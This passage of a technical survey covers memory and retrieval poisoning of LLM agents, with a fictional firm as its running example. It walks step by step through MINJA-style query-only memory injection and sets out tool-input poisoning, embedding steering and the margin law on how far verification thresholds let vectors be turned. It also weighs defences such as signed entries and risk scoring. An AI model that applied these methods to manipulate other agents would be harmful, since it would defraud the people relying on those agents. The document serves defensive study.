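Even the 62.6% may include mistakes that the agents would have made anyway. In one test of the question-answering agent with Llama 3, an older attack poisoned all the retrieved results for only 1.2% of the questions, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. That agent answered only 51% of the questions correctly without an attack. Some of the 45.1% could come from results that were only partly poisoned, but ordinary errors are a likely cause of the rest.

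At Northmere, the attacker would need stolen write credentials and a way to get the trigger phrase into a clerk's request, perhaps by putting it in an email that the clerk pastes into the chat.

### MINJA: poisoning by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues object in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (NeurIPS 2025) that attackers rarely have access to the memory or to other people's requests. Their attack, MINJA, requires neither kind of access. The attacker is an ordinary user who types questions and reads the answers. The attack mainly assumes that all users share one memory, where the agent saves past questions with its reasoning and retrieves similar ones as worked examples.

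The aim is to make the agent answer questions about one thing with data about another. In the health-record version, a question about patient A returns the prescriptions of patient B. Suppose a dishonest employee at Northmere wants questions about Delta Castings answered from the record of Delta Trading, a shell company that the employee controls. The attack would go as follows:

1. The employee asks which account Northmere uses for Delta Castings, and adds that the data for Delta Castings is now saved under Delta Trading, so the agent should refer to Delta Trading. The agent complies. Its memory now holds the question together with reasoning that begins "data of Delta Castings saved under Delta Trading".
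2. The employee asks again with a shorter addition. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and repeats its reasoning.
3. After a few more cuts the addition is gone. The memory now holds a plain question about Delta Castings, with reasoning that looks up Delta Trading.

A clerk who later asks about Delta Castings will probably use similar words, so the agent retrieves these records and follows their example. The agent composed and saved the false reasoning itself, without the employee writing anything to the memory directly.

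Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on EHRAgent, a shopping agent called RAP and a question-answering agent of their own. Each test used nine pairs of terms, and for each pair they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones. They counted an injection as successful if the agent produced the false reasoning for an attack question, and an attack as successful if the agent produced it for a later user's question.

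| Agent | Model | Data | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | GPT-4 | MIMIC-III (patients) | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent | GPT-4 | eICU (medication) | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP | GPT-4 | Webshop (products) | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP | GPT-4o | Webshop (products) | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4 | MMLU (exam questions) | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | MMLU (exam questions) | 100% | 68.9% |

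The average success rate was 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack. Performance on unrelated questions barely changed for EHRAgent and RAP, but fell by ten points for the question-answering agent.

RAP saves a record only if the user is satisfied with the result. That check doesn't stop MINJA, since the user who judges an attack question is the attacker. Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious questions. When its instructions described the patient swap, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III but none on the shopping or question-answering agents. When it was told to flag any potential risk, it caught 53 of 135 on the shopping agent, and on MIMIC-III it wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

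Giving each clerk a separate memory would prevent the basic attack, but not an attack from a hijacked account. It would also stop clerks from benefiting from each other's work, which is the usual reason for sharing a memory.

### When the memory already holds genuine entries

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that these success rates came from idealised conditions, with little in memory before the attack. They repeated MINJA on a health-record agent with 50 different wordings of the attack, all for one pair of patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini. When they stored six genuine entries before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, the rate fell to 6.67%.

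Dong and colleagues had run a similar check by varying the number of harmless questions while holding the attack constant. The table compares the two studies.

| Test | Harmless entries | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0 → 6 | 100% → 27% | 62% → 7% |
| Sunil and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 → 6 | 100% → 100% | 53% → 0% |
| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4, MIMIC-III | 25 → 100 | 100% → 82% | 69% → 31% |
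| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4, eICU | 25 → 100 | 96% → 93% | 96% → 89% |
| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4o, Webshop | 25 → 100 | 100% → 98% | 99% → 98% |

The injection rates are not comparable between the studies. Sunil and colleagues attribute the drop for GPT-4o-mini to the agent no longer retrieving the poisoned entries, a change that Dong and colleagues would count under attack success rather than injection.

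Six entries could do more in one study than 100 in the other largely because the agents searched their memories differently. The agent that Sunil and colleagues attacked ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while Dong and colleagues used embeddings. Sunil and colleagues' attack was also weaker. It used two attack questions where Dong and colleagues used 15, and in the example they print, even the shorter question contains the sentence redirecting one patient to the other. A genuine question about the same patient lacks that sentence, so it is closer to what the next user types.

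The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more entries. With four attack questions and ten entries retrieved instead of three, the attack succeeded in 38% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to become very difficult in hospital systems, which hold millions of records. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, as with poisoned documents, the size of the store matters less than how many genuine entries resemble the question. On eICU and Webshop, 100 harmless questions unrelated to the attacker's target made little difference. At Northmere, a supplier with years of recorded payments would probably be harder to impersonate in this way than one that joined last month, however large the memory is.

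### Attacks that pass a check at each step

A tester who plants a false note in an agent's memory might wrongly conclude that the attack failed if the agent's next few actions look normal. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague now at the University of Regina studied this problem in 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The colleague describes it in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished.

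Slow-drift and trigger attacks could go undetected by evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect, so a tester who stopped at the second stage would have cleared a poisoned agent. The article gives no success rates and does not name the models, so it supports testing over many sessions but does not show how often a shorter test would fail.

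Checking each memory separately has a similar weakness. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for gradual changes in agents, describes an attack called MemCollusion that combines harmless-looking fragments into a harmful whole. At Northmere, one note might record that Delta Castings is moving its finance office, another that its invoices will come from a new address, and a third that the new office uses a different bank. A reviewer could reasonably approve each note separately.

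Another approach is to watch what the agent does with its memories. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a rule for attacks in which a poisoned memory makes the agent send data to an outsider. The rule flags any run in which the agent consults its memory and then sends something. At first, it separated attacks from harmless runs well, with an AUC of 0.956 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

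In a follow-up with 13 models and 4,160 trials, the rule flagged 25 to 58% of harmless runs on models that routinely consult memory before they act, so it cannot be used alone to block actions. Northmere's agent has to look up a supplier before it prepares any payment, so the rule would flag its normal work.

### Attempts on assistants in use

Companies have already tried to plant memories in commercial assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt, including instructions meant to influence which sources the assistant remembers and recommends. The user only has to click the link. The technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and changed as their protections developed.

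Researchers have also poisoned memory through an agent's tools. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) presents GhostWriter, an attack that feeds an agent corrupted tool inputs, which the agent saves during normal work. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, about 98% of the injections succeeded and about 60% of the planted memories later took effect. As with MINJA, storing a false memory was easier than getting the agent to act on it.

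Cisco's researchers found and disclosed MemoryTrap, a method for compromising the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The weakness no longer exists in that form. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler explains that the attacker's influence reached both the agent's persistent memory and other places from which the agent takes trusted instructions. One poisoned memory could spread to later sessions, other users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task).

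Habler calls the underlying problem trust laundering, in which untrusted data mixes with trusted data and agents then treat the mixture as trusted. If Northmere's payment agent read the false Delta Castings note and passed a summary to an agent that maintains supplier records, deleting the note would leave the summary in place. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such risks. The interview includes no success rate for MemoryTrap or sign that criminals used it.

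### Scoring memories before storing them

Forcepoint, another security vendor, proposed in 2026 that agents treat each new memory as untrusted until a program has scored its risk. In the scheme that Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, sets out, the program first considers the source, with an internal wiki at low risk and an unknown web page at high risk. It then adds points:

- 30 if the text tries to shape later behaviour, with phrases such as "from now on";
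- 30 if it introduces a domain, contact or vendor that the organisation has not met before;
- 40 if it contradicts an existing memory;
- 20 if it concerns a sensitive subject, such as banking details.

If the score is high, the program rejects the memory, quarantines it, marks it as untrusted or asks the user to confirm it. It always holds a contradictory memory until the user confirms it.

The note about Delta Castings contains no telltale phrase and names a known supplier. It would score 20 for banking details, and another 40 if the agent's memory already held the old account number. If that number is only in the supplier database, the contradiction check finds nothing and the false note scores 20. A true note about a real change of bank would score the same in either case, so the scheme can identify notes to check by telephone but cannot replace the call.

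Faizan provides a short demonstration program but no measured detection rate. The program saves every memory without scoring it and applies its rules only at retrieval, so it does not test screening before storage. Its rules are also simpler than the proposal's. A memory gets 25 points if the user has not confirmed it and another 25 if it contains a word such as "vendor" or "contact", and the agent does not use any memory that scores 50 or more. These rules would block many of an accounts department's ordinary notes.

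Sunil and colleagues tested a related defence. Their program gave each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, based on checks of the generated code, its relevance to the question, known poisoning phrases and the correctness of the answer. The same language model was both the agent and its guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the program rejected all 23 candidate memories that reached it, which kept the poison out but left the agent with no memory.

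With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the program accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned. A second filter at retrieval, which excluded entries scoring below 0.5, would have removed none of them. The program accepted the poisoned entries even though it could compare answers with the correct ones in the test data, which Northmere could not do for a supplier's new bank account.

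## Signatures and hashes on stored entries

A hash shows whether an entry's bytes have changed since the hash was computed, and a signature shows whether the holder of a particular key approved them. Both checks give exact results, whereas a trust score estimates whether a new memory's text is sound. Neither check depends on what the text means, so a false entry can pass both.

### What each one proves

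A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. If Northmere hashes the Delta Castings contract chunk on arrival and again in June, matching values mean the chunk is the same, byte for byte, and different values mean it has changed.

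Comparing embeddings would not reliably detect such an edit, because changing a number barely changes the embedding. In *RAGShield*, a study of retrieval systems for US tax and benefits information, Patil (2026) compared 174 pairs of passages that differed in one number. The average cosine similarity within a pair was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. A $50,000 change moved the vector about as little as a $1 change. Either change would produce a completely different SHA-256 hash.

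A hash alone does not protect an entry from someone who can also overwrite the hash. An attacker who changes the telephone number in the contract can compute the hash of the new text and store that. Northmere must therefore either sign the hashes or keep them where the attacker cannot write.

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys, a private key sk that the signer keeps secret and a public key pk that anyone may have:

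s = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, s) = true or false

Verification returns true if the holder of sk produced the signature s for the message m. Changing one byte of m makes verification return false, and producing a valid s without sk is not feasible with today's computers. In practice, a program signs a short record that contains the hashes of the text and the vector.

A valid signature on a stored entry proves that a person or program with access to the private key signed those bytes. It does not prove that the text is true, nor does it prove when the entry was signed, because the signer also writes the date.

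### VectorPin, field by field

Wanger published VectorPin in May 2026, in the same paper as the attacks that hide data in embeddings. It attaches a small signed record, called a pin, to every stored vector. Wanger's company, ThirdKey, publishes the protocol with free implementations in the programming languages Python and Rust. The paper explains that the open licence is partly meant to make it easy for a database vendor to adopt or acquire the scheme. A pin contains:

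- Source hash: the SHA-256 hash of the chunk's text.
- Vector hash: the SHA-256 hash of the vector's bytes. Two further fields give the number format and the number of dimensions.
- Model identifier: the name of the embedding model, such as text-embedding-3-large. The signer may add a hash of the model's weights. Without it, the name is only the signer's statement.
- Timestamp: the time at which the program made the pin. A verifier may reject old pins, but the protocol does not require it.
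- Key identifier: a label for the public key that the verifier should use.
- Signature: 64 bytes, made with a common scheme called Ed25519.

There is also a version number and an optional field for the operator's own data. The signature covers everything except the key identifier and the signature itself. An attacker could therefore change the key identifier, but the check would then fail because the verifier tries only the public key registered under the new identifier.

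Hashing works on bytes, and computers can write the same number as different bytes. In four-byte form, 0.5 is 00 00 00 3F with the least significant byte first and 3F 00 00 00 in the opposite order. In eight-byte form it is 00 00 00 00 00 00 E0 3F. Two programs that used different formats would get different hashes for the same vector, even if nobody had tampered with it. VectorPin fixes one order, least significant byte first, and records whether each number takes four or eight bytes.

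Text that looks the same can also produce different hashes, because "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The protocol therefore converts text to a standard form (Unicode NFC) before hashing it. The signed record also has sorted fields and no spaces. ThirdKey tests both implementations against the same examples so that a change in one cannot silently invalidate pins made by the other.

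### What a failed check tells the operator

The verifier reports different failures separately, because they call for different responses.

| Outcome | What the verifier found | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Vector tampered | The stored vector does not match the vector hash | Somebody changed the vector after signing |
| Source mismatch | The text does not match the source hash | An edit, or a pipeline that now cleans text differently |
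| Model mismatch | The pin names a model other than the expected one | An unfinished change of model, or a substituted model |
| Signature invalid | The signature does not fit the pin and the named key | A forged or altered pin |
| Unknown key | The verifier has no public key under that identifier | An attacker's own key, or an outdated list of keys |

Wanger suggests that a source mismatch may only require a new pin, since a harmless pipeline change can cause it. For the edited contract, that response would be a serious mistake, because the fraudster's telephone number produces a source mismatch and a program that automatically made a new pin would put a valid signature on the fraudulent entry. Wanger's general procedure for failed entries is safer: take the entry out of retrieval, raise an alert and rebuild the entry from the source document.

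The verifier always checks the signature, but it compares the text, vector and model only if the caller supplies them. Wanger describes a quick check of the signature alone at retrieval and a full check during audits. The quick check would pass the edited contract, because the attacker left the pin untouched and its signature is still valid. Northmere should therefore supply the text at every retrieval, which adds one hash per chunk. It should also refuse entries without a pin, or an attacker could avoid the check by deleting the pin.

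Compression complicates the vector check. In Wanger's tests, the vector store Qdrant kept the original vector next to its eight-bit codes and returned the original on request. A match shows that the original is intact, but not that the codes used for search are. An index in the FAISS library that used product quantisation kept only codes. The vectors rebuilt from them had a cosine similarity of 0.76 or 0.88 to the originals, depending on the compression. Because their bytes differ from those the signer hashed, the verifier would report tampering for every unaltered entry.

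A pin also stays valid when it is copied along with its text and vector, so an attacker could copy all three from a test collection into the live one, or from one customer's collection into another's. The optional field has reserved names for the collection, record and customer, and an operator who fills them in and checks them can detect the copying. Wanger is considering making these regular fields in the next version, because a control that depends on optional metadata is easy to get wrong.

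Wanger tested the data-hiding attacks at length but presents VectorPin's ability to detect them as a property of the design, not a benchmark result. This is reasonable for changes made after signing, because any change to a vector's bytes changes its hash. The check is stricter than retrieval requires. For example, doubling every value in a vector leaves its ranking by cosine similarity unchanged, but VectorPin reports it as tampering.

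Wanger's May 2026 survey of seven vector stores found no such check built in, so operators have to add their own unless vendors have added one since. The survey lists access logs as available in Pinecone and Weaviate, available but off by default in Qdrant and Milvus, and absent from Chroma. An access log could show whose credentials the attacker used to open the Delta Castings contract, but not whether the text still matches what the pipeline stored.

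### Signed packs and separate roles

A pin covers one entry, but an organisation that sends a knowledge base to many sites can sign each update as a whole. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes such an update, called a knowledge pack, which holds the texts, their index and a manifest. The manifest lists the hash of every file, so one signature on it covers the whole pack. A Raspberry Pi 5 took about 4.4 milliseconds to check the signature and all hashes of a 950-passage pack, a tiny fraction of the time it needed to compute the embeddings.

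That quick check stopped only three of nine attacks on the update process. It accepted any pack with intact files and a signature from any key that the device had ever trusted. An old pack meets those conditions, and so does one signed with a key that the publisher has since revoked. The second verifier in the test had four more requirements:

- the key that the manifest names must be trusted and not revoked, and the signature must fit that key;
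- the pack's sequence number must be higher than that of the installed pack;
- the pack must not have expired;
- its embedding model must match the one on the device.

This verifier rejected all nine attacks, but only after a correction. The first version accepted a signature from any trusted key and then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker could sign with the revoked key and name the current one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the error during review, added the attack to the test set and repeated the tests. VectorPin prevents this attack by trying only the key named in the pin.

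Even with these measures, anyone with a valid key has power over the whole knowledge base. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore describe packs with separate roles. A content key lets its holder add chunks, but replacing or deleting an existing chunk requires signatures from a minimum number of editors. Each pack also lists its changes and identifies the pack it follows. A transparency log, a record that allows only additions, makes it harder to send different devices conflicting histories.

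They tested this scheme on 19 updates, and the verifier made the expected decision in 17. The layered checks rejected all twelve structural attacks, which break the rules on signatures, history or permissions. Both errors came from a program that screens the content of the texts. It held back one harmless addition and mishandled a poisoned one that did not overlap with existing content.

The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and their company, securagen.ai, develops commercial software in this field. The result shows that the program enforces its rules against attacks its designers thought of, but not how often an intruder would find one they missed. The error with the revoked key shows how easily designers can miss an attack.

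Under this scheme, a thief with one employee's content key could not delete Northmere's telephone rule or change the number in the Delta Castings contract. The thief could still add a notice that the rule no longer applies, as in the CorruptRAG attack. Northmere could require two editors for any addition about bank accounts. That would be practical for policies, but not for an agent that saves dozens of notes a day.

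### The five cases

The table shows what a full VectorPin check would find at Northmere if the ingestion service signs every entry it creates and the attacker does not have the key.

| Case | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| 1. Outsider's passage | Passes. The service signs the notice from the portal like any other text |
| 2. Edited passage | Fails with a source mismatch, or an unknown key if the attacker makes a new pin under a label of their own |
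| 3. Steered vector | Fails if the change came after signing, passes if it came before |
| 4. Missing or old passage | Passes. A deleted entry leaves no pin to check, and an old entry still has its valid one |
| 5. Authorised falsehood | Passes |

The check works well against stolen database credentials, which let an attacker write to the store but not sign entries. The attacker can get around it by editing the contract earlier, in the folder the pipeline reads from. The service then embeds and signs the fraudster's number, and every later check passes. Wanger recommends combining pins with signed records of the earlier steps. One such system, in-toto, has each step of a pipeline sign what it received and produced.

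Northmere could keep out anonymous uploads, such as the outsider's notice, by requiring a signature from the supplier. The signature would show that a notice came from the supplier, but not that the notice is accurate or that the supplier's computer was secure when it signed.

### Falsehoods with a valid signature

Patil proves that checking each document's signature but not its claims does not lower the success rate of an insider who has a valid signing key. The insider can change a number in a document and sign the result. Because the signature is valid, the system admits the document, and the attack succeeds as often as it would without the check.

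This is a logical argument, not an experimental result, and it applies only to insiders authorized to sign the document. Separating roles reduces the number of these insiders. A signature also shows whose key approved the false text, which may deter an employee even though it does not stop the attack.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a poisoned knowledge pack signed with the publisher's real key. They chose 30 questions that their language model had answered correctly and added five passages to the pack with a false answer to each. The pack passed every check, including those on sequence number, expiry and revocation. With this pack, the model answered none of the 30 questions correctly and gave the false answer to 14. Thirteen of those 14 answers also passed the study's three checks on retrieval and answers, one of which tested whether the retrieved text supported the answer. As in PoisonedRAG's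 main experiment, the false passages could fill the whole prompt.

Because a signature cannot detect a false number, Patil's system, RAGShield, adds two checks. One program finds dollar amounts and percentages in each text, works out what each refers to, and compares it with figures for the same item elsewhere in the collection. If three sources give a standard deduction of $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, the program blocks the document. A second program flags changes outside the usual season for announcing new rates.

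In a test on 2,742 passages from five US tax authority publications, RAGShield detected all 430 altered figures, while a baseline that compared embeddings missed 82% of them. Complete detection was likely, however, because Patil altered only figures that the program had already found in at least two passages, which were 86 of the 199 different figures in the collection. The program has nothing to compare a figure with if it appears only once.

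To simulate an adaptive attacker, Patil tried seven ways of disguising a figure, such as writing "$15.5K" or spelling the number out in words, and overall detection fell to 69%. The program missed 43 disguised figures, all because it failed to recognise them as amounts. Patil argues that such forms also make a language model less likely to repeat the false figure. That is plausible for "103.3% of the prior year amount", which requires a calculation, but less so for a number written in words.

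The comparison also depends on the other sources not being poisoned. The program still detected 83% of attacks when up to a third of the reference figures were poisoned, but it detected 46% when all of them were.

At Northmere, a similar program could compare the account number in a new note with the supplier database and the signed contract. It would need new rules for recognising account numbers, and suppliers can change banks at any time of year. It would flag the forged Delta Castings note, but it would also flag a genuine change of bank, so a person would still have to make the telephone call.

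### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals the private key can make a valid pin for any text and vector. Wanger recommends keeping the key in a key-management service or a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key, and letting only the embedding service use it. This makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder who takes over the embedding service can still have any entry signed for as long as the intrusion lasts.

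In a routine key change, the operator gives verifiers the new public key, starts signing with the new private key and withdraws the old public key later, so old pins remain valid in the meantime. If the old private key has been stolen, this overlap also keeps the thief's pins valid. Withdrawing the old public key immediately makes every pin signed with the stolen key fail verification, including the genuine ones. Verifiers cannot use timestamps to tell genuine pins from forged ones, because the thief can choose any date. A transparency log that the thief cannot rewrite would help, since a backdated pin would be missing from its earlier records.

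Northmere would then have to rebuild the affected entries from source documents it has reason to trust. If it just made new pins for the store's current contents, the forged entries would get valid signatures again.

A record of each entry's origin can limit the work of removing poisoned entries. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, propose withdrawing entries by source when a publisher or credential is compromised, and by ingestion batch when only one batch is suspect. Withdrawing too few entries leaves related poison in place, while withdrawing too many removes good ones. For the reason in Patil's proof, their system never gives an entry lasting approval on provenance alone and requires a separate check of the content to agree.

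### What governments recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint, non-binding guidance on securing AI data. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), it is intended for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

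NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends using hashes to detect changes to data in storage and in transit. It also recommends recording where data comes from and how it moves through the system in a signed database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can alter data unnoticed. It advises organisations to sign the original version of a dataset, and anyone who changes it to sign the revision. It also advises organisations to check outside data for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to sign it on arrival.

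The advice on signed revisions covers data for training, fine-tuning and other processes that change a model's parameters. It does not cover a retrieval corpus, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The advice on provenance is wider and includes data for operating AI systems, so it applies directly to Northmere's knowledge base. Signing revisions to the knowledge base would be a sensible extension of the guidance.

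VectorPin would only partly meet this advice. NSA wants signature schemes that resist quantum computers, but version 1 of the protocol allows only Ed25519, which does not. The guidance also calls for the person who made a change to sign it. A pin from the ingestion service identifies a program, so Northmere would also need the employee's signature on the document.

According to the guidance, content credentials, which are signed provenance records attached to media files, cannot on their own show whether content is true.

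It also recommends storing each updated item as a new entry and documenting the changes, although older material may have to be deleted. In a vector store, the old and new versions of a policy would both be close to the clerk's question. The agent could then retrieve last year's telephone number, which would still have a valid signature. Northmere can avoid this by keeping the full history in the ledger and only the current version in the search index.

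## Checking that a vector matches its text

In Northmere's third case, a signature does not expose the steered vector if an employee altered the vector before the ingestion service signed the entry. Wanger acknowledges this limit of VectorPin. Reviewing the text would not help either, because the passage about postal addresses is genuine.

Vectors can also be wrong before they reach the company. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, point out that sites such as Hugging Face offer datasets with precomputed embeddings, which users often load without checking them. Their Black-Hole Attack adds vectors near the centre of the stored ones, a region that is almost empty in real collections but close to many unrelated questions. With about 1% of the store poisoned, the malicious vectors appeared in about 30% of top-ten results. Placing them at the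 centres of separate clusters raised this to about 80%. The attacker can attach any text to such a vector, because the store does not check that the text matches the vector.

An obvious check is to embed the stored text again and compare the result with the stored vector. Honest vectors seldom match exactly, so a verifier usually accepts a stored vector v if its cosine similarity to the recomputed vector f(t) reaches a threshold τ:

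accept v if cos(v, f(t)) ≥ τ

The threshold sets the tolerance, the angle by which an honest vector may differ. An attacker can use it too, and in *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much control over search results this gives the attacker.

### Why honest vectors differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which the machine rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. An embedding model performs many additions, and different processors do them in different orders.

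Gudur (2025), in *Valori*, ran the same program and embedding model on a Windows PC and a MacBook. All five numbers that Gudur compared differed between the machines. The first was about −0.0637 on both, with a difference of about 0.00000003. The cosine similarity between the two machines' vectors stayed above 0.9999.

Gudur's own system, Valori, converts vectors to fixed-point integers on arrival, so machines that receive the same vector store and search it identically. This conversion does not make the embedding reproducible, because two slightly different results can still round to different integers.

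Results can also vary on a single machine. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about software for serving language models, the main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which changes how the sums are split.

This helps reconcile two studies of embedding models. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, embedded the same texts five times with each of three models, with fixed settings, and got identical vectors every time. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, also varied the load on the server. A server that computed one text at a time, with a fixed order of additions, gave identical vectors for all 337 documents, even on another machine with the same type of graphics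 processor. A common serving program without these safeguards gave different vectors for at least 332 of the 337 when it processed documents concurrently. Moving to another type of graphics processor changed the vectors of every document.

Rounding noise of this kind is small. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured an angle of at most 0.04 degrees between the same model's vectors on x86 and ARM processors. Shorter number formats can add more. For vectors of length one, Wang and Tallent's results correspond to about 0.03 degrees between 32-bit and ordinary 16-bit numbers, and 0.36 degrees for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits.

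Running the embedding model in eight-bit arithmetic, which saves time on small devices, has a much larger effect. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared eight-bit and 32-bit vectors from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM), a small embedding model. The median similarity was 0.956, an angle of about 17 degrees. To accept 99.9% of genuine vectors, they had to lower the threshold to 0.904, which allows an angle of up to 25.3 degrees.

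### The margin law

Suppose the clerk's question about Delta Castings lies 40 degrees from the telephone rule and 45 degrees from the passage about postal addresses, its closest rival. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the difference, here 5 degrees, the margin of the query q:

m(q) = θ_c − θ_g

θ_g is the angle between the query and the right passage, and θ_c is the angle between the query and the closest wrong one. A verifier with threshold τ accepts any turn of up to α = arccos τ. The attacker does best to turn the rival's vector straight towards the query, since no other turn of the same size brings it closer. This reduces the rival's angle to θ_c − α, or to zero if α is larger than θ_c. The rival therefore takes first place when

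θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as m(q) < α

A threshold of 0.99 allows a turn of up to 8.11 degrees. The address passage can then move from 45 to 36.89 degrees, ahead of the telephone rule at 40. A threshold of 0.999 allows only 2.56 degrees, so the passage gets no closer than 42.44 degrees and stays behind the rule.

An attacker who can change both vectors could also turn the telephone rule's vector away from the question. At the threshold of 0.999, this doubles the available angle to 5.12 degrees, just enough to overcome the 5-degree margin. The published exposure figures account only for turning the rival vector, so they understate what this attacker can do.

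For a set Q of queries, the share that an attacker could hijack is the share with a margin below the tolerated angle:

HR(τ) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 𝟙[ m(q) < arccos τ ], summed over all queries q in Q

As before, 𝟙 is 1 when the condition holds. Northmere could calculate this share from its honest vectors and a log of past questions, without running an attack. On 300 questions, the law's prediction matched a simulated attack exactly at every tolerance. The match confirms the calculation but is weak evidence about real attackers, because the simulated attacker makes the move that the derivation assumes.

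The law gives the exposure of each query separately. An attacker who turns the address passage towards one question may turn it away from another, so an exposure of 25% does not mean that one altered index would hijack a quarter of all queries. The closest rival may also be a harmless passage with much the same content as the right one.

The law also covers only the loss of first place. Northmere's agent reads five chunks, so the telephone rule would still reach the prompt in second place. To push it out of the top five, an attacker would need five rivals that can each overtake it, so the relevant margin is the one to the fifth-closest rival, which Northmere can calculate in the same way. A second model that reorders chunks based on their text would probably put the rule back on top if it was still among the candidates.

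### How many questions are exposed

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis applied the law to SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They used two embedding models, MiniLM and the larger BGE-M3, and kept only questions for which the right passage ranked first before any attack. For half of these questions, the margin was less than 5.2 degrees with BGE-M3 and less than 7.4 degrees with MiniLM.

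They also simulated an attacker who does not know the clerk's exact words and instead turns the rival's vector towards the average of other questions about the same passage. The table gives the share of questions for which each attacker could put a wrong passage first.

| Threshold | Allowed angle | BGE-M3, exact question known | MiniLM, exact question known | BGE-M3, similar questions known | MiniLM, similar questions known |
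|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 (rounding noise) | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 (eight-bit arithmetic) | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

With BGE-M3, even requiring a similarity of 0.99 leaves three quarters of the questions open to an attacker who knows their wording. The columns for similar questions are closer to Northmere's case, because a fraudster can guess what staff will ask about but not how they will phrase it.

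The percentages cover only questions for which the search had already ranked the right passage first, which were 78% of the answerable questions with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. Over all answerable questions, the exposure with BGE-M3 at a threshold of 0.999 is therefore about 19%. The last row combines BGE-M3 with an angle that the researchers measured only for MiniLM, so it does not describe a real BGE-M3 installation.

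An operator can often avoid such a loose threshold by recomputing the embeddings in 32-bit arithmetic. If the publisher's vectors were also 32-bit, the verifier could use a tolerance close to rounding noise. This took less than twice as long as eight-bit arithmetic on the Raspberry Pi, where embedding the test collection with MiniLM took 72.9 seconds in 32-bit and 41.6 seconds in eight-bit.

Margins were also small in the four other collections, which cover scientific claims, medicine, finance and debate. The median margin ranged from 2.1 to 7.2 degrees, depending on the collection and model. At a tolerance equal to rounding noise, the highest exposure was 5.5%, for BGE-M3 on the debate collection ArguAna. In 18 of the 23 exposed cases there, the rival was an exact copy of the right document, so the swap would do no harm. Without such duplicates, exposure was at most 1.2% in any collection.

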